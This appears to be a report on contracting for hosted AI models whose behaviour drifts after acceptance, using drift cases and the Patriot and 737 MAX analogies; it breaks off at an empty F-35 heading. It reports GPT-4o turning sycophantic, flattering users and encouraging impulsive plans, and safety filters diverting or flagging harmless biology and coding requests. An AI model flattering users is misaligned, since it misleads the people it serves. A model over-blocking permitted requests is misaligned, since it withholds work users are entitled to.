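# Contracting for AI models that change after delivery

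## How an AI model changes after it is delivered

When a government buys the use of an AI model today, it usually buys a service. The model runs on computers that belong to its developer or a cloud company, and the buyer's software sends it text over a network and receives an answer. The supplier of such a hosted model can update it, send some requests to a different model, or withdraw it, even after the buyer has tested and accepted the system. The system in use a year later may therefore not be the one the buyer tested, a problem that contracts for trucks mostly avoid but contracts for hosted models have to address.

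Suppose an agency that pays sickness benefit awards a contract in September 2025 for a tool that drafts replies to claims. The tool takes a claimant's letter and medical evidence, looks up the agency's guidance and current rates, and drafts a reply with the decision, the amount, the reasons and the deadline for an appeal. A caseworker corrects the draft and signs it. In November the agency runs 500 closed cases through the tool, and experienced caseworkers score the drafts. The scores meet the standard set in the contract, and the agency accepts the tool in December. The test baseline is the exact configuration and conditions of use in those tests, including the model version and the mix of claims. By the contract's second year, much of that baseline may have changed.

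### Three forms of delivery

The agency could have bought this tool in three ways. Its own developers could write the application and send requests to a hosted model through an API, the interface by which one program calls another. It could buy a finished claims product from an integrator, a contractor that builds on a model that another company makes and controls. Or it could obtain the model's weights, the billions of learned numbers that make up the model, and run the model on machines it controls. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record the August 2025 release of two models whose weights can be obtained this way, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b.

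The customer's control over a model depends on how the model is delivered. The *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026) from CoSAI, an industry coalition on AI security, divides duties by three types of cloud service: managed application, managed platform, and infrastructure that the customer runs. For the model itself, the customer has no duties in a managed application, evaluates and chooses the model on a managed platform, and is responsible for everything on infrastructure it runs. CoSAI wants exactly one accountable party for each component. But its matrix marks the information, application and platform layers as shared for anyone who buys a managed application or platform, and an unexplained change in a benefit letter could start in any of those layers.

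Microsoft, which sells finished AI applications, advises organisations to begin with them because they demand the least expertise and responsibility. That is reasonable advice for a small agency, but finished applications give the buyer the least control over what can change. The buyer may also have less bargaining power. The Open Contracting Partnership's *Contract clauses* suggests that buyers of off-the-shelf AI check the vendor's standard terms for gaps, while buyers of customised or purpose-built systems can write their requirements into the contract.

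### The layers that produce an answer

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. Under the simplest rule, greedy decoding, it adds the highest-scoring token to the text and repeats the calculation. Because each calculation depends on the text so far, one different token early in a letter can change the rest of the letter.

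Retraining a model's weights is the deepest kind of change and can shift every score at once. Some suppliers offer both a snapshot, which is a dated version they undertake not to alter, and an alias, which is a name they can point at newer versions. Suppliers sometimes reverse their own updates. In June 2025, OpenAI rolled back a version of its o4-mini model within a week, after automated monitoring detected a rise in content flags.

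A model with fixed weights can still give different outputs for the same input, because the arithmetic can vary. Computers round numbers, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c). *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1.0 in two different orders. The two sums differ in the last digit in BF16, a common 16-bit number format, but agree in a 32-bit format. The order of additions depends on the chips, the serving software that divides up the work, and the batch of requests the machine handles together. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) illustrates the effect with a recipe whose third ingredient, after sugar and flour, is eggs in one run and butter in another. Other customers' requests in the same batch can therefore change the agency's letter.

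Rounding changes the model's choice only when it raises the second-highest score, relative to the highest, by more than the gap between them, so the two scores must be close. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) ran six small models in two 16-bit formats, using the same prompts and hardware. The two formats produced different text for 49% to 100% of prompts, depending on the model and the test. For one model on school mathematics, the median gap was about 0.00001 where the texts first differed, against 5.9 in comparable prompts where they matched.

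Differences in a model's text often don't affect whether its answer is correct. Another of the models in Du and colleagues' tests wrote identical code in the two formats on only 26.2% of programming tasks, but both versions passed or both failed on 97.6%. On the mathematics problems, though, 19% of its final answers switched between right and wrong. Yuan and colleagues varied chip type, chip count and batch size across twelve set-ups. They found that one reasoning model's accuracy had a standard deviation of about nine percentage points on a competition mathematics test with only 30 questions, and about one point on a set of 500 problems. Neither team tested the very large models that an agency would probably rent, so the mechanism is more likely to apply to those models than the exact percentages are.

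Sampling settings control how the system picks among the scores. Most services pick at random from the likely tokens, and a setting called temperature controls how often they pick a token other than the most likely one. Anthropic removed that setting in Claude Opus 4.7, and the effect depended on how customers accessed the model. OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many model companies, told customers that their temperature values would be ignored. In *Opus 4.7 not functioning on Bedrock because of Temperature deprecation / 400*, a support thread for the coding tool Cursor, Cursor staff traced a failure to a temperature value that their product still sent and the model no longer accepted. Anthropic had restricted these settings once before. Its guide for customers moving from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4.5 warns that a request that sets both temperature and a related control, top_p,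 will now fail.

How long a model reasons is another setting that intermediaries handle. On 22 June 2026, OpenRouter began passing on an effort value that it had previously ignored for newer Claude models. A customer who had set that value months earlier would have started getting a different service that day.

The system prompt is the standing set of instructions sent with every request. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), it is easy to modify but affects output less than further training does. Small changes to it can still matter. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes how the company added a line to its coding product's system prompt on 16 April 2026, limiting final responses to 100 words unless the task required more. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no harm, but a broader set of tests then found a 3% drop on one evaluation, and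 Anthropic removed the line on 20 April. A similar instruction from an integrator might make the benefits tool leave out the paragraph on appeals.

Safety filters are smaller AI systems that screen a model's inputs and outputs. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with filters that diverted nearly all biology requests to a less capable model. On 7 August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced a retrained filter that cut these diversions by about 85% in the company's own tests. Lab results and symptoms, which are common in sickness claims, were among the topics it stopped diverting. A tool built on Fable 5 to assess such claims could therefore have used the less capable model to read medical evidence in July and Fable 5 itself in late August, with no change in the product name.

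An attached blood test could trigger the switch to a substitute model even if the claimant asks nothing about biology, because Anthropic's filters also check files, search results and material from connected systems. The company's own apps notify the user of the switch. According to Anthropic's developer guide, a blocked request through the API returns a success code with a refusal inside, and the developer has to arrange the substitute model. Software that checks only for error codes would miss the refusal. Filters can become stricter as well as looser. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that a new cybersecurity filter flags harmless coding requests more often than the old one did.

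Routing means sending a request to one of several models, and suppliers do it for cost and speed as well as safety. In the ChatGPT version of GPT-5, OpenAI used a router that picked a fast model or a slower reasoning model for each request, with smaller versions taking over once a user reached a usage limit. OpenAI kept retraining the router on users' behaviour, so the same question could later go to a different model even if no model had changed. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, described another router that could switch models message by message when a conversation turned sensitive or emotional. Letters about illness and lost income seem likely to trigger such switches. Buyers who use the API can avoid ChatGPT's router by calling a model directly, but an integrator may have built its own. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that even professional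 testers of Fable 5 could not readily tell whether the full model or a lesser one had answered.

Finally, the tools a model can call and the documents the system retrieves for it can change. Suppose the agency's developers force a lookup in the rates table before every draft. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* lists forced tool use as unsupported, and a request that demands it fails. If the agency moved to that model, the developers could only leave the lookup up to the model and check afterwards that it had happened. The retrieved documents mostly belong to the buyer, and revising a guidance note can change a draft just as new weights can.

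The table below sets out who can usually change each layer. Individual contracts will differ.

| Layer | Hosted model | Integrator's product | Weights run by the buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Model company | Model company; integrator chooses the model | Buyer |
| Precision and serving software | Model or cloud company | Model or cloud company | Buyer |
| Sampling settings | Buyer, within what the model accepts | Integrator | Buyer |
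| System prompt | Buyer | Integrator | Buyer |
| Safety filters | Model or cloud company; buyer can add more | Model company and integrator | Buyer |
| Routing | Model company; buyer sets its own substitutes | Model company and integrator | Buyer |
| Tools and documents | Buyer | Integrator; buyer supplies documents | Buyer |

The right-hand column looks simpler than it is in practice. Du and colleagues note that serving software converts the same set of weights into whichever number format its defaults or its operator select. A routine software upgrade by the agency's own technicians could therefore change the drafts.

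### Four kinds of change

Most of these changes look alike to a caseworker, who sees the same sort of letter get a different sort of draft. The general term is behaviour drift, which means a change over time in how a deployed system responds to the same inputs, whatever the cause. The cause matters for a contract because it determines who knew about the change, who could have given warning and who should pay for new tests.

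An agency can plan for an announced update, but the announcement may give little detail. When OpenAI updated GPT-5.5 Instant in ChatGPT and the API on 28 May 2026, it promised more readable answers with fewer bullet points. It did not specify which layers it had changed, so an agency could not tell from the announcement whether to retest the model's arithmetic or only the layout of its answers.

Unannounced changes can be deliberate or accidental. On 10 January 2026 OpenAI deliberately shortened two of ChatGPT's thinking-time settings and shortened a third by mistake, which it corrected on 4 February. On 26 March Anthropic shipped a caching fault in its coding product that made the system discard its earlier reasoning at every turn. The fault had passed human and automated code review and several kinds of testing, and the company took more than a week to find the cause. In August and early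 September 2025, users complained for weeks about worse answers from Claude before Anthropic traced them to three faults, which InfoQ (2025) locates in infrastructure, routing and the compiling of code for its chips. Anthropic's public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), lists the incident as closed on 17 September. A duty to give notice does little about accidental changes, since the supplier cannot report a change it has not yet found.

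A model stops working on its retirement date, and deprecation is the advance notice of that date. Suppose the agency built its tool on the GPT-5 snapshot dated 7 August 2025. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists notice on 11 June 2026 and shutdown on 11 December 2026, about a year after the agency accepted the tool. OpenAI gives at least six months' notice for generally available models, barring safety or compliance concerns, but preview models may get two weeks. It also scheduled its Evals platform, where customers could build and run their own tests, to close on 30 November, eleven days before the model. A model can also become unavailable without notice. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 for every user on 12 June 2026, when US export controls took immediate effect, and restored it on 1 July.

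The last kind of change starts with the buyer. In April the agency loads new benefit rates. In the summer it extends the tool to carers' claims, which the 500 test cases did not include, and busy caseworkers begin to sign drafts they would once have rewritten. The November scores no longer reflect how the tool is being used, even though the supplier has changed nothing and broken no promise.

### What acceptance takes for granted

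Under US federal purchasing rules, acceptance is the buyer's formal acknowledgment that the supplies or services delivered conform to the contract (*46.501 General*). The revised text of Part 46, published as *FAR Overhaul*, defines it as taking ownership of "existing identified supplies tendered" or approving "specific services rendered". This works well for a truck, which is the same truck the day after it passes inspection, so inspecting it gives some evidence of how it will perform for years. With a hosted model, the buyer takes possession of nothing, and approving the November drafts is evidence about later drafts only while the layers underneath stay the same.

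Sustainment means keeping a fielded system working, supported and safe over its service life. For a truck, this is largely repair, which returns the vehicle to a condition that inspectors once approved. An agency may be unable to restore an AI model in the same way, because the approved model may no longer be on the supplier's computers. In that case, sustainment consists largely of moving to successor models and finding out how they behave.

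Changes after delivery make recertification, the renewed approval of a system after it or its use has changed, a regular expense. Replacing the model on 11 December clearly warrants it. The case is less clear for a retrained filter or a new rates table. If an agency had its caseworkers score 500 drafts after every such change, few of them would be available to answer claims.

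## Documented cases of hosted models changing in use

Outside researchers and suppliers have described several cases in which a hosted model changed while customers were using it. Most of the detail comes from postmortems, the accounts that companies write after a failure. These cases show what changed, who noticed and how long the repair took, but they can't show how common such changes are, because suppliers write postmortems only about problems they have found and choose to disclose.

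### GPT-4 and the prime numbers, 2023

By the summer of 2023, many users of OpenAI's GPT-4 were convinced it had become worse since its release. OpenAI denied degrading it. Willison (2023), a software developer, suspected that people were just seeing more of the model's flaws as the novelty wore off. But he also told a reporter that "the lack of release notes and transparency may be the biggest story here".

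In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) gave identical prompts to the March and June snapshots that OpenAI offered of GPT-4 and the older GPT-3.5. In one task, they asked each version whether a number was prime, using 500 different numbers, and told it to reason step by step. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June, while GPT-3.5's rose from 7.4% to 86.8%. GPT-4's average answer shrank from 821 characters to about four, because the June version skipped the reasoning and usually just answered "No".

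Results on three other tasks were more mixed. On 50 easy programming problems, the share of GPT-4's answers that ran exactly as written fell from 52% to 10%. The June version had started to put formatting marks around its code, although the prompt asked for code only. It also answered 5% of 100 sensitive questions directly, down from 21%. On 467 visual puzzles, it did slightly better overall but failed some that the March version had solved.

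The prime-number result drew the most attention, but the test was flawed. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) pointed out in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that all 500 numbers were prime, so the right answer was always yes. They ran the same test on 500 composite (non-prime) numbers and found that the March version of GPT-4 almost always called a number prime, while the June version almost always called it composite. GPT-3.5 had changed in the opposite direction. When the models wrote out their reasoning, they mostly listed the divisors to try but didn't do the divisions.

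Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish a model's capability, which it acquires in months of expensive initial training, from its behaviour, which companies regularly adjust with cheaper further training called fine-tuning. They concluded that the update had changed the model's behaviour and that the study did not show a loss of capability. They had a similar objection to the programming result, because the researchers had not checked whether the code was correct without the formatting marks.

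Chen and colleagues added 500 composite numbers in a revision that October, and GPT-4's accuracy on the mixed set fell from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June. A model that always answered "composite", or always answered "prime", would score 50%, so the critics' account fits the June figure well but the March figure less well. This may be because Narayanan and Kapoor had left out composites with a factor below 30, which made theirs harder to recognise. The March version probably did something useful on the easier numbers that the June version, given the same prompt, did not.

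The agency with the benefits tool could make the same mistake. Suppose all 500 of its closed cases had ended in an award. A tool that approved every claim would get every decision right, and an update that made it more cautious would seem to make it much worse. To prove that a tool has become worse, the agency needs cases with both outcomes and has to score each draft's correctness separately from its layout. It also needs the old version for comparison, but in 2023 OpenAI kept snapshots available for only a few months.

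Even a sound test leaves room for argument about the cause of a low score. In a talk in October 2023, Narayanan and Kapoor listed sensitivity to prompts among the hard problems in evaluating language models, because a low score may reflect the wording of the prompt more than the model. James Zou, one of the study's authors, told Scientific American (*Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*) that it was very difficult to say in general whether the models were getting better or worse. A supplier could therefore tell the agency, truthfully, that the model is as capable as ever and only needs a new prompt. If the contract guaranteed only the model's capability, the agency would have to pay for finding that prompt and retesting the tool.

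### GPT-4o and flattery, 2025

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged their impulsive plans. OpenAI monitored early use over the weekend and by Sunday saw that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt as a stopgap. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours, so the episode lasted about five days.

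OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update generally did well on the company's prepared test sets and in an A/B test, which compared the reactions of a small share of users who tried the new version with those of other users. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but those with specific concerns mostly mentioned tone and style. None of the release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave the good test results more weight than the testers' vague unease and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

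The cause was a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One used ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward in training. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and notes that user ratings can favour agreeable answers. Users' approval therefore helped to shape both the update and, through the A/B test, the decision to release it. An agency that judged its tool by how much caseworkers liked the drafts would be prone to miss the same problem.

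OpenAI published two postmortems on the GPT‑4o update. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, came out on 29 April and attributed the problem to too much attention to short-term feedback. In it, OpenAI promised wider testing and more control for users, but did not mention release notes. In the longer second postmortem, published on 2 May, OpenAI admitted that it had not announced the update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle, and that its release notes had contained too little information. It promised to announce future updates to the models in ChatGPT, whether "subtle" or not, and to explain the known limitations of each.

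That was an improvement on 2023, but the promise is narrow. It covers models in ChatGPT, so OpenAI could argue that it did not apply to the shortened thinking times of January 2026, which were a change of settings. A list of known limitations also depends on what the company has tested. If OpenAI had published such a list on 24 April, it probably would not have included sycophancy.

### Faults in the machinery, 2025

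Claude's answers got worse in August 2025, though Anthropic had not meant to change its models. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes the three faults that led to complaints.

The longest-lasting fault was in routing. Anthropic had set up some servers for requests with a context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) of up to a million tokens. From 5 August, some short requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to those servers by mistake and got worse answers. At first this happened to 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change to load balancing (how work is spread across machines) unintentionally sent many more requests to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests were misrouted.

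These percentages understate the effect on individual customers. *A postmortem of three recent issues* explains that the routing was "sticky", so a user whose request had gone to the wrong server was likely to have later requests sent there too. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product, had at least one request misrouted.

The other two faults began in late August and affected how the service turned the model's scores into text. One was a configuration error that sometimes put stray Thai or Chinese characters into answers. The other came from new code for choosing tokens, which exposed an older bug in a compiler, the program that translates engineers' code into instructions for a chip. The bug affected the step that finds the highest-scoring tokens, so the service could pick a wrong token even when the model had scored every token correctly. Quality fell although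 the weights had not changed, so fixing the system to a named snapshot would not have protected a customer.

Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic's engineers found the complaints hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback. They started to investigate in late August, when complaints became more frequent and persistent. According to a timeline on the developer site faun.dev, Anthropic reversed the configuration error on 2 September and corrected the routing on 4 September, 30 days after that fault began. It removed the compiler fault from Claude Haiku 3.5 on 4 September and from Claude Opus 3 on 12 September.

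Customers who rented the models through another company's cloud waited longer. The routing repair was completed on Google's Vertex AI on 16 September and on Amazon's Bedrock on 18 September. Yet Anthropic's public incident log had described the fault as resolved on 9 September and listed only Anthropic's own services as affected. An agency on Bedrock could have read that the problem was over when the repair there was still nine days from completion. The risk was much smaller on these clouds, though, with misrouting affecting 0.18% of requests on Bedrock and less than 0.0004% on Vertex AI.

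Small shares like these are hard to catch with an ordinary test. If the agency had called Sonnet 4 directly and rerun its 500 cases in mid-August, about four would have gone to the wrong servers, too few to change the overall score noticeably. During the worst hour of 31 August, about 80 would have gone there. Statistical audits that query a service repeatedly have the same difficulty.

Willison notes that Anthropic had already reported other serving faults that summer, which affected Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 for 56.5 hours. Some users suspected that the company was saving money by serving a weaker model at busy times. Anthropic replied that it never reduces quality because of demand, time of day or server load. Nothing in the published record contradicts that, but customers had no direct way to check it.

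### Coding products and goblins, 2026

The fullest supplier account from 2026 is also Anthropic's, and covers three changes to Claude Code. Two are the caching fault and the 100-word limit described earlier. In the third, on 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium because long thinking could make the program look frozen. In its tests, medium effort had produced slightly worse results much faster.

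Anthropic explained this decision in a message inside the product, and users could switch back. Most kept the new default, and many then complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic restored the old setting on 7 April, after 34 days. A notice may do little good if its recipients don't act on it, so an agency would need to assign someone to read such messages and decide whether to retest.

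The caching fault lasted 15 days and the word limit lasted four. Because the three changes affected different users at different times, they looked like a general, erratic decline. According to Fortune (2026), a senior AI executive at the chipmaker AMD called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks", and some users felt "gaslit" by Anthropic's responses. At first, neither Anthropic's tests nor its staff's use of the product reproduced the problems.

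Part of the reason was that staff were not using quite the same product as customers. An internal experiment with message queues made the caching fault harder to reproduce, and an unrelated change in how the program displayed the model's thinking hid the fault in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested the public version. Anthropic promised to have more of its staff use the exact public version, to run a broad set of tests on every change to the system prompt, and to release changes gradually if they might make the model less capable. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) describes further requests from some users for a notice whenever the system prompt changes.

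The changes did not affect the API, so an agency whose developers called the model directly would have noticed nothing. But they reached the Claude Agent SDK, a kit that other companies use to build their own products. An integrator that had built the benefits tool with it could have passed the faults on without changing its own code.

After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT's answers rose by 175%. OpenAI noticed this while investigating complaints that the model was too familiar with people, and did not find it alarming. The increase continued in later models. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces it to the training for an optional "Nerdy" personality, which had unintentionally rewarded metaphors about creatures. That personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins.

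The habit also spread to answers that did not use the personality, probably because OpenAI reused some of the model's own outputs as training material. The company withdrew the personality in March 2026, but GPT-5.5 was already in training and picked up the habit too, so OpenAI added an instruction to suppress the habit in Codex, its coding product. A caseworker would notice a mention of a goblin in a letter refusing sickness benefit, but the same process could presumably spread a habit that is harder to see, such as stating appeal deadlines slightly more vaguely.

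A hosted model's performance can change even when the model has not been updated. When OpenAI's Codex team investigated complaints about declining quality, it tested the model on each type of hardware in use. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* reports slightly worse performance on some older machines, which the team then removed. A customer's results could have depended on which machine handled the request.

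### Which changes a supplier could have announced

The table groups the cases by the layer that changed. In several, the supplier could have announced the change but did not yet know its effect.

| Layer | Case | Was advance notice possible? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | GPT-4, March to June 2023 | Yes, of the new version; its changed habits would have needed testing first |
| Weights | GPT-4o, April 2025 | Yes, of the update; OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy |
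| Weights | Goblins, GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5 | Not of the habit at first; yes by GPT-5.5, when staff saw it in testing |
| Routing | Claude Sonnet 4, August 2025 | No |
| Serving software | Anthropic's configuration and compiler faults, 2025 | No |
| Hardware | Older machines running Codex | Only after OpenAI had compared the machines |
| Reasoning effort | Claude Code, March 2026 | Yes, and Anthropic explained it in the product |
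| System prompt | Claude Code, April 2026 | Yes, of the new instruction; early tests showed no harm |
| Product software | Claude Code caching fault, March 2026 | Yes, of the intended change; no, of the fault |

A notice can be useful even when the supplier doesn't know what effect a change will have. If OpenAI had announced the GPT-4o update a week early, a customer could have arranged to read a sample of answers over that weekend. The customer would not have known to look for flattery, but might have noticed it.

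A supplier can't warn customers of an accidental fault until it starts to take complaints seriously. Anthropic began investigating in late August 2025 and opened its public incident in the first week of September. An agency told about the investigation immediately could have had caseworkers check drafts more closely during some of the worst days.

Announcing every change in advance would not solve this. Anthropic could have told customers about the load-balancing change of 29 August, but it considered the change routine. Customers notified of every routine change would soon stop reading the notices, and a notice about this one would have given them no reason to expect worse answers.

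## Fielded systems that outlived their tests

Weapons and aircraft also change after their tests, and the record of what went wrong is often fuller than anything published about hosted models. After a disaster or an expensive delay, government investigators can obtain the code, internal emails and design records. They have done so for a missile battery that ran far longer than its designers expected, an airliner whose flight software gained more control over the plane late in development, and a fighter jet that the US military accepted before its new software was ready for combat.

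### The Patriot battery at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 soldiers. The Patriot battery that protected Dhahran's air base did not fire at it. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, traces the failure to how the battery's control computer handled time.

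The Patriot's designers intended it to shoot down Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles in Europe, flying at up to about 1,500 miles an hour. Crews would move it often to avoid detection and run it for only a few hours in each place. In Saudi Arabia and Israel, batteries mostly stayed in place to defend bases and cities against Scuds, which flew at about 3,750 miles an hour. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours when the Scud arrived.

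When the radar picked up a possible Scud, the computer predicted where the missile would appear next and examined only that area, the "range gate". If it found an object there, it confirmed the object as a Scud. The prediction depended on the missile's speed and the time of the last radar detection, so an error in the time moved the gate away from the missile.

The clock counted tenths of a second in whole numbers. Robert Skeel, a computer scientist, explains the error in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile* (July 1992). To get seconds, the computer multiplied the count by 0.1, but 0.1 has no exact form in binary, just as one third has none in decimals. The computer's 24-bit registers cut the number short, making it too small by about one part in a million, so each tick lost slightly less than a ten-millionth of a second. After 100 hours, or 3.6 million ticks, the clock had lost about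 a third of a second, in which a Scud travels more than half a kilometre.

GAO published these figures for the effect of running time:

| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Approximate shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

According to the Army's Patriot office, the system could not track a Scud once the range gate had shifted by 50%, which happened after about 20 hours. At Dhahran the shift was five times as large.

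Rounding alone should not have caused this, because tracking depends on the time between two radar pulses. Suppose the pulses occur at t₁ and t₂, and the conversion reduces a time by a small fraction e. If it reduces both times, the computed interval is (t₂ − t₁)(1 − e), which is wrong by one part in a million. If it reduces only the first, the interval is (t₂ − t₁) + e × t₁, and the error grows as long as the system runs.

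Skeel attributes the mismatch to a wartime software update, in which programmers added a more accurate time conversion to cope with fast missiles. The program needed it in about half a dozen places, but they did not insert it in all of them, so the computer subtracted an uncorrected time from a corrected one. GAO does not mention this, and Skeel does not say who told him. But unlike GAO's account, his explains why such a small rounding error mattered. The battery probably no longer matched the system that had been tested, both in how the Army used it and in its software, which the Army modified six times during the conflict.

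The Army had two weeks' warning. Israeli commanders attached data recorders to their Patriots, which American commanders had declined to do because they feared the recorders would cause a shutdown. On 11 February the Patriot office received Israeli data showing a 20% shift after eight hours. Officials assumed that other crews did not run their systems for that long, but they wrote a correction and released it on 16 February. They did not calculate from the data when the system would fail, although simple proportion gives 20 hours.

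On 21 February the office warned crews that "very long run times" could shift the gate, but did not say how long that was. Officials assumed that nobody would run a battery long enough for it to lose its targets. A restart would have reset the clock to zero in 60 to 90 seconds. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

A long-running test would have exposed the fault, and the Army did conduct an endurance test afterwards. But a test plan based on the original design would have had no reason to include 100 hours of running. No rule tied the system's approval to how it was used. If the operating instructions had stated the longest run tested, and had required a restart or a new test beyond it, the crew would have had a specific limit to follow. Repeating the longest test run after every software update would also have caught the incomplete correction.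 Neither rule would necessarily have saved the soldiers, since, as Skeel notes, there are serious doubts about whether Patriots could hit Scuds at all.

The agency with the benefits tool could write down the limits of its testing. Suppose the longest file among its 500 closed cases had 40 pages. If caseworkers begin attaching ten years of hospital records, the tool is working outside the test baseline, even if no layer of it has changed. Software can count pages and hold back any case above the limit, whereas a warning about "very long files" would leave each caseworker to guess how long is too long.

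### MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX

The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) was software on the Boeing 737 MAX that could push the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. Boeing added it because the aircraft might otherwise have failed the handling requirements for some high-speed manoeuvres. The original version acted only in conditions that airliners rarely meet and could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees.

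In March 2016, a year before the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the Boeing 737 MAX, Boeing changed the design of MCAS, the software that automatically pushes the aircraft's nose down. Test pilots had found that the aircraft handled badly near a stall at lower speeds. The new version could act at those speeds and move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees, about four times as far as the original. False readings from a sensor set off MCAS repeatedly on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing all 346 people on board.

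Some people whose work depended on the redesign did not learn of it. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a team of experts from the FAA, NASA and the aviation authorities of nine other countries or regions, found in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) that Boeing had not updated the certification plans or the preliminary safety assessment to describe the expansion of MCAS to low speeds. FAA engineers could not have learned from the documents Boeing submitted how far MCAS could move the stabiliser or which signals it used.

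The clearest example is in the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the committee's Democratic staff. At 8:00 on 30 March 2016, two senior Boeing managers approved a redesign of MCAS. At 11:16, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 emailed an FAA official asking to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual and training material. The official agreed without knowing of the redesign. The committee could not establish whether the Boeing pilot knew of it.

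Boeing replied that it had told the FAA and foreign regulators about the wider operating range "on numerous occasions", and that FAA staff had watched the new version in flight tests. The Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that the FAA "was not completely unaware of MCAS", but that Boeing's information was fragmented and went to disconnected groups. Boeing's reply may be true, but it is not much of a defence, because the person deciding what pilots should read had not been told about the wider range.

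Boeing also had a reason to make MCAS sound minor. In 2013, its employees planned to describe it outside the company as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might bring "greater certification and training impact". One of the programme's main goals was to let pilots of the previous 737 switch to the MAX without simulator training. A supplier of hosted models has a similar incentive if its contract makes it pay for new tests after every "material" change but lets it decide which changes are material.

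The redesign mattered more because Boeing assumed that a pilot would respond to a false activation within four seconds, in line with FAA guidance for test flights. MCAS moved the stabiliser by 0.27 degrees a second, so in four seconds it would move little more than one degree, which Boeing thought a pilot could correct. At that rate, the original limit would have stopped a single activation after about two seconds, while the new limit allowed it to continue for about nine.

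The evidence for the four-second figure was weak. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies to support the FAA's guidance, and it cited a NASA study in which airline pilots took substantially longer even when they expected the event. In a Boeing simulator in November 2012, a test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to a false activation and judged the outcome "catastrophic". Boeing cited that result repeatedly in internal documents from 2015 to 2018. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, Boeing never gave the result to the FAA, because no rule specifically required it to.

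Another weakness was in a part that Boeing had not changed. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time for the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, although the aircraft had two. These sensors were the same as on the previous 737. Under the rules for modified aircraft, Boeing had to assess each change and the "areas affected by the change". The new software depended on the sensors but did not affect them, so the rules gave Boeing no reason to reassess them. Some members of the review recommended extending the rules to "areas affecting a change".

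That recommendation applies well to AI systems. The benefits tool might use a separate program to read scanned medical certificates, and that program might sometimes confuse a 1 with a 7. An older model might have ignored a date that made no sense, while its successor might accept the date and refuse the claim. Testing only the new model would not reveal this, because the error comes from the unchanged reading program and causes harm only when the two are used together.

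The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing and the FAA followed the rules for deciding how to certify a modified aircraft. A better rule would have reopened the safety assessment whenever software gained the power to do more on its own, and required every approval to name the version it covered. When Boeing asked to shorten the manual, it would then have had to identify which version of MCAS pilots did not need to know about, and the FAA official could have asked what had changed since the previous version.

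Someone independent also has to apply such a rule. The FAA at first reserved approval of two safety analyses covering MCAS for its own staff, but in the last months before certification it delegated both to Boeing employees authorised to act for it. The FAA office overseeing Boeing had 45 people, including 24 engineers, while Boeing's delegated organisation had about 1,500. An agency with two people who understand its AI system would be in a similar position if it relied on the supplier to judge whether an update was safe.

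The benefits tool would gain power if it did more without a caseworker. At acceptance, the tool drafts letters and a caseworker signs them. Suppose the integrator later adds a feature that sends routine awards automatically. The model and its scores may be unchanged, but an error that a caseworker used to correct now reaches the claimant. The old scores would no longer be enough to approve the system, because they measured drafts that someone was going to check.

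### Technology Refresh 3 on the F-35

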